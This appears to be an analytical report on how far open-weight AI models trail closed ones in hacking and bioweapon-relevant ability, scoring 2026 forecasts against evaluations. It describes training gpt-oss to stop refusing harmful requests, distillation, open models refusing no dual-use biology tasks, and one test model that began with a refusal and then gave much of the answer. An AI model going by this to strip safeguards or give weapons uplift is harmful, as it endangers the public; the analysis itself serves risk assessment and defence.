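On the day of the announcement, Logan Graham of Anthropic said other AI companies would take six to eighteen months to release models with similar capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). That window runs from October 2026 to October 2027. The prediction covers both closed and open-weight models, and the same article reports that OpenAI was already working on something similar.

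On 5 May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a narrower forecast. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reports that he said organisations had six to twelve months before Chinese models equalled Mythos, which would be between 5 November 2026 and 5 May 2027. Because the leading Chinese developers publish their weights, this is close to a forecast about open models.

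Two other sources forecast open models directly, and both gave a lag of six to eighteen months. Nathan Lambert counted from when a lab first had the model internally, while Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* described how far open-source models trail the frontier.

Some predictions are too vague to score. SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected "many other companies" to develop models of this class within six to twelve months. By December at least two had, OpenAI and Moonshot, but it is unclear whether two companies count as "many".

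### Three open-weight models, July to November

Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and CAISI (2026) released a joint preliminary assessment. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome, K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The most serious outcome on this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

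On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable closed models had completed it six or seven times.

The security company Irregular then ran its own copy of K3. It reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve anything in CyScenarioBench, the suite of multi-stage attacks in which GLM-5.2 had failed every task. But K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, a harder suite of open-ended research on real software.

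K3's lag behind closed models differs on each of these tests. It first completed "The Last Ones" 111 days, or 3.6 months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it was far less reliable on that range than Mythos Preview. The announcement is the starting date because Anthropic never released the model to the general public. On ExploitBench, K3 was still far below the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, so the lag on that test was already over 3.6 months and still growing. Irregular dates the first solves by closed models on CyScenarioBench to early 2026, which puts K3 roughly four to seven months behind on that test.

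Z.AI announced the next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August and planned to release the weights two weeks later. *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI's description of the model, reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Both models have the same pretrained base, so the whole gain came from post-training. Z.AI reports 78.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 76.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best closed models.

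Z.AI's 54.4% is close to CAISI's 57% for Mythos Preview, but the scores come from different testers, so they don't establish that an open model had nearly caught up in under five months. Z.AI ran each task on three revisions and counted every capability the model showed on any of them, which may be more generous than CAISI's method. CAISI's own scores for GLM-5.2 also differ by three points between two of its reports.

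Independent evaluators disagreed about whether GLM-5.3 had repeated the spring jump in overall hacking ability. CAISI estimated that it was four months behind the frontier. Counting back from August, that is April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were new. Epoch's hacking index put it six to seven months behind, at January or February, before either model was announced.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

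On 8 December AISI announced that K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and by its own account the model was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

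| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: small company network with antivirus on every machine, 23 steps | 3 of 10 completed, step 20 on average | 2 of 10 completed, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced: the same, but the model starts outside the network | 1 of 10 completed | none completed, step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy: well-secured network with no planted weakness | none of 12 completed | none of 12 completed |

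Small differences in success rates are not meaningful here, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI did not test other skills such as exploit development. But the comparison did not favour Kimi K3.1 Pro, because AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off. AISI ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and the model refused nothing.

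Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 148 days after Mythos 5, a lag of 4.9 months. Faisal's figure of about four and a half months fits the October launch on Moonshot's own service, where Moonshot could still monitor users and cut them off. The lag from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the publication of the weights is 211 days, or 6.9 months. This is an upper limit, because a model somewhat weaker than K3.1 Pro might have matched Mythos Preview earlier.

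| Open-weight model | Test and tester | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (27 July) | "The Last Ones", first complete attack (CAISI and AISI) | 3.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench (CAISI and AISI) | over 3.6 months, not yet matched |
| Kimi K3 | CyScenarioBench, first solve (Irregular) | about 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (late August) | hacking scale (CAISI) | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | hacking index (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
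| Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November) | three new ranges (AISI) | 4.9 months |

### How the July results could mislead

Someone who read only the joint assessment of Kimi K3 could easily have concluded that open models were missing an ability rather than slow to gain it, because K3 scored 32% against 76% and never achieved code execution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered a good explanation, suggesting that K3 might have learned partly from the outputs of American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about writing exploits, and K3 could match the American models on standard benchmarks without learning that skill.

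That may well be true of K3, but it did not hold open models back for long. Three weeks later Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 had scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments, which a developer can do without help from a closed model.

Despite the zero, K3 can sometimes achieve code execution on tasks easier than those in ExploitBench. ExploitGym is a larger test, run with the usual security protections switched off, that counts a success only if the model achieves code execution. When Z.AI ran K3 on 869 of its tasks, K3 succeeded on 36 with a limit of two hours per task and on 70 with a limit of six.

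It would also have been a mistake to conclude in July that a model with Mythos-level hacking ability was already free to download, because K3 failed to complete the range in nine of its ten attempts. K3 had, however, completed an attack that only a handful of closed models could complete, and Irregular suggested that the distance to the frontier might be shrinking on some long tasks. K3 looked even closer to the frontier on general ability. Cross (2026), in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*, reports that it came within three points of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index.

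CAISI called the results of its assessment preliminary and noted that K3's position on its hacking scale was based on one benchmark, while other models' positions were based on several. It would have been a mistake to read a gap in points as a gap in months. The weights of K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more post-training, came out 100 days after those of K3.

### Scoring the predictions

AISI's result for K3.1 Pro is the best available evidence of when open models reached the level of the spring jump, so the table uses 4 November as the date they reached it. The table also includes three forecasts that anyone could have made by adding a measured lag to 7 April, though AISI didn't publish its own lags until July.

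| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Graham: similar models from other companies | October 2026 to October 2027 | OpenAI got there by mid-August at the latest |
| Amodei: Chinese models equal to Mythos | 5 November 2026 to 5 May 2027 | one day early |
| Lambert and Flare: open models in 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | inside, near the start |
| AISI's lag for 2026, 4 to 7 months | 7 August to 7 November 2026 | inside, near the end |
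| AISI's lag for most of 2025, 6 to 10 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 | inside, near the start |
| Epoch's lag in general ability, 3 months | early July 2026 | about four months too early |

Graham's prediction did worst among those made by people. According to Z.AI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on ExploitBench by 14 August and scored far above the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. That was nearly two months before Graham's window opened. If GPT-5.5 counts as similar, the prediction failed within the month.

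Amodei's forecast was off by only one day, which is good, but the capability arrived at the very start of every window that a person named. The middle of Amodei's window was February 2027 and the middle of Graham's was April, so someone who planned for either midpoint would have expected the capability later than it came. Windows of six to eighteen months are also hard to miss, so an "inside" in the table is weak evidence of skill.

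The forecasts based on measured hacking lags did better than AISI's warning would suggest. Both include the actual date, and the newer one spans only three months. The forecast based on the lag in general ability was badly wrong. An open model had come close to the best closed ones on general tests by July, but none matched the Mythos models on network attacks until November. K3.1 Pro itself was 64 days behind on Raschka's general measure but 148 days behind on AISI's cyber ranges.

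All these scores assume that the ranges are the right measure of Mythos-level hacking. Epoch found the clearest jump in exploit development, and as of early December nobody had independently shown that an open model matched Mythos Preview at it. By that measure, Amodei's forecast would still be unresolved, with five months left.

Faisal reports that AISI now expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. Zero Energy provides a clear test of this prediction, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every completed run and K3.1 Pro failed all twelve attempts. We should know within a year or so whether an open model can solve it.

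### Would a trend line have done better?

Forecasters can estimate when a capability will arrive, before any closed model shows it, by extending the trend in past scores. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He told a US House subcommittee on 4 June that this method would have been enough to predict the capabilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argues that both models were on trend and should not have surprised anyone.

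Meserole's main example is a forecast from early 2025. Researchers predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the public set of software bugs, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%, which Meserole calls only slightly above the projection.

This support is weaker than it sounds. SWE-bench tests whether models can repair software, not attack it. Small gains near the top of the scale also represent large changes in the odds of solving a task. Going from 87% to 93% nearly doubles the odds, and going from the 80% of a few months earlier to 93% more than triples them.

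The evidence on hacking itself mostly goes against him. AISI found both models well above its trend, and Epoch put Mythos Preview seven months ahead in exploit development. After GPT-5.6 Sol came out, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* described both Sol and Mythos as very large leaps over the earlier trend. The jump may have extended beyond hacking. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's own index of general ability rose by about eight points in the two months before Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

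Meserole has a better case on vulnerability discovery. An AI agent found a flaw in the database SQLite in the summer of 2024. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley reported 15 previously unknown flaws and Google reported about 20. Epoch also thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Meserole and Epoch can therefore both be partly right, because the ability to find flaws improved steadily while the ability to exploit them jumped.

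A forecast based on the trend in exploit development would have been much too late. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, the trend pointed to a closed model of that ability in about November 2026. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months would have put the open model between March and June 2027. But K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November 2026, and its results on AISI's ranges were comparable to Mythos Preview's.

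This comparison is rough, since Epoch's interval runs from three to thirteen months and its index does not measure the same thing as AISI's ranges. But it shows that a closed release can reveal a jump the trend missed, and that forecasters can correct most of the resulting error by restarting the forecast from the release date. When progress is smooth, the trend is the better tool because it can warn people before anyone has the capability.

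Irregular records when models first solve any part of a test that all models had previously failed. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Closed models began solving parts of it in early 2026, and K3 followed in July. These dates are easy to check and don't depend on how anyone builds an index. A first success matters to defenders even if the model usually fails, because repeated attempts are cheap. According to Faisal, a successful run by K3.1 Pro on AISI's new ranges cost about $42.

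A first success is weak evidence of how good a model is. By June, Mythos Preview was solving 29% of CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5 was solving 37%, according to scores Epoch collected, so an open model that had just scored above zero could still be far behind them. On "The Last Ones", K3's single success came 3.6 months after Mythos Preview, and three more months passed before Moonshot published weights that AISI found comparable to a Mythos model. It would be sensible to treat a first success as the earliest date a capability becomes openly available, and the date when open models match closed ones in reliability as the deadline for having defences ready.

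### When an open model is ahead

The forecast assumes that closed models reach a given level of capability before open-weight models do. According to Z.AI's figures, that did not happen on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can use descriptions of 1,507 past software vulnerabilities to crash the affected programs. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Fable 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reported this as GLM-5.3 beating the American models.

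GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 is about eleven tasks, from a single run of a test on which chance alone moves a score by roughly one percentage point. Epoch had also concluded in June that CyberGym was essentially saturated and that Mythos Preview was already near the test's limit. The result is therefore better evidence that CyberGym can no longer separate the best models than that an open model had taken the lead. The score of Mythos Preview, a closed model, had already served as the warning four months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

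Real exceptions are possible, though, especially in finding vulnerabilities, where the gap between open and closed models seems smallest. SC Magazine UK reports that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 in a test by researchers at the security company Semgrep. Z.AI says that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. If that happens to a developer whose model is already at the frontier in some skill, no closed model will have shown the skill first, so a forecast will have no earlier date to add the lag to.

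Defenders would then depend on the open developer to test its own model and tell them the results before publishing the weights. The developer would decide how much time to leave them between the warning and the release. Z.AI planned to leave two weeks for GLM-5.3, so defenders would have had that long to prepare for anything that model was the first to do.

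## What the forecast can say about biological weapons capability

In hacking, the forecast starts from something a closed model has been shown to do, such as completing an attack on a simulated network. In biology, it starts from precautions that two developers took in 2025 because they were unsure what their models could do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. Open-weight models have very probably matched both models since then. It is much less certain that this enables more people to make a biological weapon, because nobody has shown that the closed models did.

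### Two precautionary warnings

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections when a model passes a capability threshold, or when Anthropic can't yet tell whether the model is far enough below it. For Opus 4, these protections were AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes filters against detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It later explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop CBRN weapons.

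OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High despite having no definitive evidence that it met this threshold. OpenAI's previous models were already close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it.

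The test results were mixed. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. But they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. On questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but still fell short of the median of 19 PhD scientists. On a virology test it did no better than its predecessors, and even the older GPT-4o had beaten the average human score. Using the virology test to date the capability would therefore put the start of the forecast well before July 2025, while the protocol test would not yet give a start date.

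When a developer can't rule out that a closed model has a capability, adding the lag gives the date when nobody will be able to rule it out for open models either, not the date when open models will probably have it. That date also depends on company policy. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical level for biological weapons. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat every human expert on a virology test run by SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses the biological risks of AI.

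The warnings have become only slightly firmer since. OpenAI repeated its statement that it lacked definitive evidence when it released GPT-5, and it was still treating new versions of its models as High in August 2026. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic assessed that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the next threshold, which concerns helping experts make new ones.

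### Trials with people

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three ways to test for misuse: automated tests, experts trying to get harmful help from the model, and human uplift trials. An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with similar people who don't, so it comes closest to measuring what a weapon-maker would gain.

AI clearly helps with written and computer-based work. In Anthropic's trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical errors. A similar experiment by other researchers in 2023 had found no significant difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access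 to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On SecureBio's virology test, the novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without.

The benefit is much harder to see in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted practical virology tasks. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Among participants who stayed to the end, 80% of those with AI grew cells, compared with 63% of the others. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but it is one of several comparisons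 and could be due to chance.

Anthropic had also found no uplift in a 2024 laboratory pilot with only eight people and fairly basic tasks, but in that case the reason was that both groups did surprisingly well. A trial can detect uplift only if the tasks are hard enough for some people to fail without AI and easy enough for some to succeed with it. Neither laboratory trial has yet achieved this for a complete procedure.

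The evidence therefore supports a warning about planning and knowledge more than a warning about weapons. The 2026 trial tested models from mid-2025, and better models may help more.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, a few weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, having first tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They also trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser.

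OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions this test was meant to answer. The first was whether malicious training could bring the model up to High, and OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance open models' abilities in biology. OpenAI thought this unlikely, because on most tests some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

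The comparison with closed models gives one of the few lags in biology that can be dated. On four sets of questions from SecureBio, the maliciously trained gpt-oss did about as well on average as OpenAI's o3, a closed model released 3.6 months earlier. On OpenAI's biology tests, it scored below o3 on all but one, where it led by a single point. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so in August 2025 open models were probably still slightly short of the level that had worried OpenAI in July.

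Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models this training, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do at worst. The omission is harmless for the decision about gpt-oss, since stronger open models would make its release matter even less, but it is a serious gap for the forecast. With a browser, DeepSeek's R1 scored only three to five points below the trained gpt-oss on SecureBio's questions. If the same training would also have improved R1, open models were closer to the threshold than anyone had measured.

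OpenAI's two decisions are also in some tension. In July it argued that it should take precautions early because small steps add up. In August it published the gpt-oss weights partly because the step beyond existing open models was small. OpenAI had separately found that gpt-oss was below High, and without that finding, the comparison with other open models would have been a poor justification.

### What a model knows and what it refuses

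Later results on open models mix measures of a model's knowledge with measures of how often it refuses to share it. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. The first finding concerns knowledge, so it bears on the lag between closed and open models. The lack of refusals means that an attacker can use this knowledge without modifying the model.

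CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI's graders scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so wrong instructions would score the same as equally detailed correct ones. CAISI also tested the American models with their outer filters on. The result is good evidence of how easily people can get answers out of GLM-5.2, but not of how far it trails American models in biology.

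Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 prompts in SecureBio's refusal test. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary member of the public asks. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 52 models refused anywhere from under 10% of the dangerous prompts to almost all of them. The best-scoring open-weight model refused less than half. Scores can also change without a new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30% within three months after Google added filters to its service.

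Refusals distort tests of knowledge as well. If testers count a refusal as a wrong answer, then

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions.

Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's questions about dangerous human pathogens. Suppose it had answered 10% and got 70% of those right. Its score would be 7%, and an open model that answered everything and got 40% right would seem far ahead. Counting refusals as wrong answers therefore makes the lag between closed and open models look too short. Testers can count only the answered questions, but this overstates the ability of a model that refuses the hardest ones. SecureBio also saw a test version of GPT-5.5 begin with a refusal and then provide much of the answer.

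The cleanest way around refusals is to test a version of the closed model without them, which only its developer can supply. OpenAI supplied one for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. On one set of multi-step computer tasks, that version set a new record, while the version meant for launch refused outright. An outsider with access only to the public model would have learned nothing about its ability on those tasks.

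### Why the lag is hard to measure

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its figure of four to seven months for hacking. Few estimates are available for biology, and they are rough.

| Evidence | Open-weight model | Lag in biology |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's question sets, 2025 | gpt-oss after malicious training | 3.6 months behind o3 |
| OpenAI's own tests, 2025 | gpt-oss after malicious training | over 3.6 months, o3 not yet matched |
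| SaferAI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | "a few months" |
| SecureBio's general estimate, 2026 | open models as a group | around 4 months |

SecureBio doesn't explain how it arrived at four months. The figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for general ability, so it may not come from biology tests.

A deeper difficulty is that tests in biology measure something further removed from the harm than tests in cybersecurity do. Testers can see whether a model's attack on a simulated network works, but after a model answers a question about virology, somebody would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work to cause harm. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio has been trying to move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it expands harmful capabilities.

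Question sets have also lost much of their value as warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and once all the leading models beat the experts, a higher score no longer indicates how much more harm a user could do. The tests can still rank models, since Sol scored only about 54% on the virology test, so they could still measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. SecureBio's index of biological ability, which is calculated in the same way as Epoch's general index, would suit this purpose.

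Laboratory trials would measure biological weapons capability better than the forecast can, but they are too slow to give early warning. Marshall and colleagues call uplift studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained. The trial with 153 novices used models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. If open models lag closed ones by about four months, they had already caught up with the tested models by the time the results were published.

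Some of the relevant results never become public. Most leading developers run their own private biology tests, and SecureBio keeps several of its question sets secret so that they can't end up in training data or help an attacker. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. When CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, the evaluation they published covered hacking.

Despite all this, it is fairly safe to say that open models have reached the level that prompted the two 2025 warnings. GLM-5.2 came out almost 13 months after Claude Opus 4 and 11 months after ChatGPT agent. Both gaps are longer than ten months, the top of the range of lags for hacking benchmarks. Filtered training data might have held an open model back, but gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini even though OpenAI had halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini.

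Someone with GLM-5.2 therefore probably has about as much help as a user of Opus 4 without safeguards had in mid-2025. Judging by the trials, that help makes plans and answers much better and improves laboratory work by an unknown but probably modest amount. A forecast of help for experts is now more useful, and Anthropic thinks its models have not yet crossed that threshold. SecureBio's specialists have already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgment.

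### Four months against the time defences take

A lag of about four months is short compared with the time that biological defences take to develop. The fastest vaccine programme so far, for COVID-19, took nearly eleven months from January 2020, when the virus's genetic sequence was published, to December, when a vaccine was first authorised on the basis of a large completed trial. Most of the world waited longer for doses. A warning about an AI model isn't enough to start developing a vaccine, because it doesn't identify a pathogen. But the warning can justify building factories in advance, or buying protective equipment that works against many pathogens.

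Another defence is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check their customers and the sequences they request. The technical check is quick, but making it universal requires governments to act. In September 2025, Anthropic welcomed the American government's plan to strengthen screening. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that two senators introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 4 February 2026, more than eight months after the release of Opus 4. With a four-month lag, open models would have matched Opus 4 in September 2025, over four months before the senators introduced the bill.

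Precautionary warnings have the advantage of coming early. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it said that its next models might need ASL-3. If open models still can't take a novice through the laboratory work, defenders have had more than a year and a half since then to prepare, which is enough for some of the slower measures. But they would have had to start while the developers were still unsure that the danger was real.

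## What makes the lag shorter or longer

The forecasts so far take the release date of a new closed model and add the lag measured on past releases. This works only while the causes of the lag stay much the same, and in late 2026 they were changing. Open-weight developers had learned to improve a finished model a great deal in two or three months. American companies and the US government were also trying to cut Chinese developers off from the closed-model outputs and rented American chips they relied on.

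### Cheaper training and published methods

Most open-weight developers have less money than the leading closed ones, and falling costs let them catch up. If the cost of a given level of performance halves every *h* months, a developer with a smaller budget reaches that level after

lag = *h* × log₂(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget).

Together, the trends that Pilz and colleagues cite for computing prices and algorithms halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every six and a half months. At that rate, a developer with half the leader's budget would be six and a half months behind, and one with a quarter of it would be thirteen months behind. These numbers are only illustrative, because the data for both trends end in 2022 or earlier and the algorithm trend comes from image recognition.

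The lag depends on the ratio of the two budgets, so it grows if closed developers raise their spending faster than open developers do. Cheaper training probably does not fully explain lags as short as four months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes Chinese companies as building competitive models at substantially lower cost than their American rivals, so they have probably had other help.

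Published methods help shorten the lag, because a developer who reads how others solved a problem can skip the failed experiments. Moonshot released a 47-page technical report with the weights of Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) adds that the company published some of the software it uses to run AI agents at scale. Moonshot claims that K3's new architecture delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of computing power. If so, a developer who adopts it needs 40% of the chips for the same result.

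Closed developers can also read published methods and apply them on larger clusters, so publishing a method does more to help open developers catch up with one another than with the closed frontier. Publication shortens the lag most when closed developers already had an equivalent method.

### Post-training on an existing model

Training a large model from scratch is slow and expensive, but post-training starts from a model that has already been trained and can change its abilities much faster. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in a simulated workspace, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Hacking suits this method well because a program can check whether an attack worked.

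Z.AI made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 in this way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable. Its verdicts counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, and by mid-August GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

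Moonshot's gain was larger. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro, published 100 days later, solved 81.0%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Neither company seems to have intended its model to become this good at hacking. Z.AI deliberately rewarded its model for finding flaws, but the model got better at exploiting them than Z.AI intended. Moonshot traced its model's skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks, though the skill may still have grown more than Moonshot wanted.

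Jumps like these make the early end of a forecast more important. Once a strong base model has been published, the original developer or someone else can improve it greatly within weeks. Moonshot AI says that adding computing power to its reinforcement learning now brings "stable, predictable returns". If that is right, the company can probably predict a jump that outsiders can't.

### How much distillation contributes

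In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about the practice. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

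Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and it still takes computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on other people's breakthroughs. This dependence supports the forecast, because a student model can't copy a skill until a teacher model has it and uses it in its answers. Distillation therefore shortens the lag but keeps closed models ahead. A developer whose model learns from its own practice tasks, as GLM-5.3 did, doesn't have this limit and could reach a new skill before closed models do.

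American accusations of distillation grew during 2026. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. In September, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the same month that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude, which it linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

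One of the weaker distillation accusations concerns GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at Graphistry, which had tested the model on security work, suggested it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not respond to Axios. GPT-5.5 had been out for less than two months when GLM-5.2 appeared, which left little time to collect its outputs and train on them. Distillation is also not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing systems.

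US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

There is very little evidence on how much distillation shortens the lag. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's figure of 200 million exchanges doesn't show how many were used in training or how much the models improved.

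One of the few estimates of how many months distillation takes off the lag comes from DeepSeek. According to The News International, researchers there estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely. Distillation would then be shortening their lag by three to six months, or by a third to two thirds, so both the American and the Chinese description could be roughly right. But this is a second-hand report of an internal guess about one company.

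Blocking distillation may lengthen the lag. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. On 23 November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

### Did filtered outputs hold Kimi K3 back?

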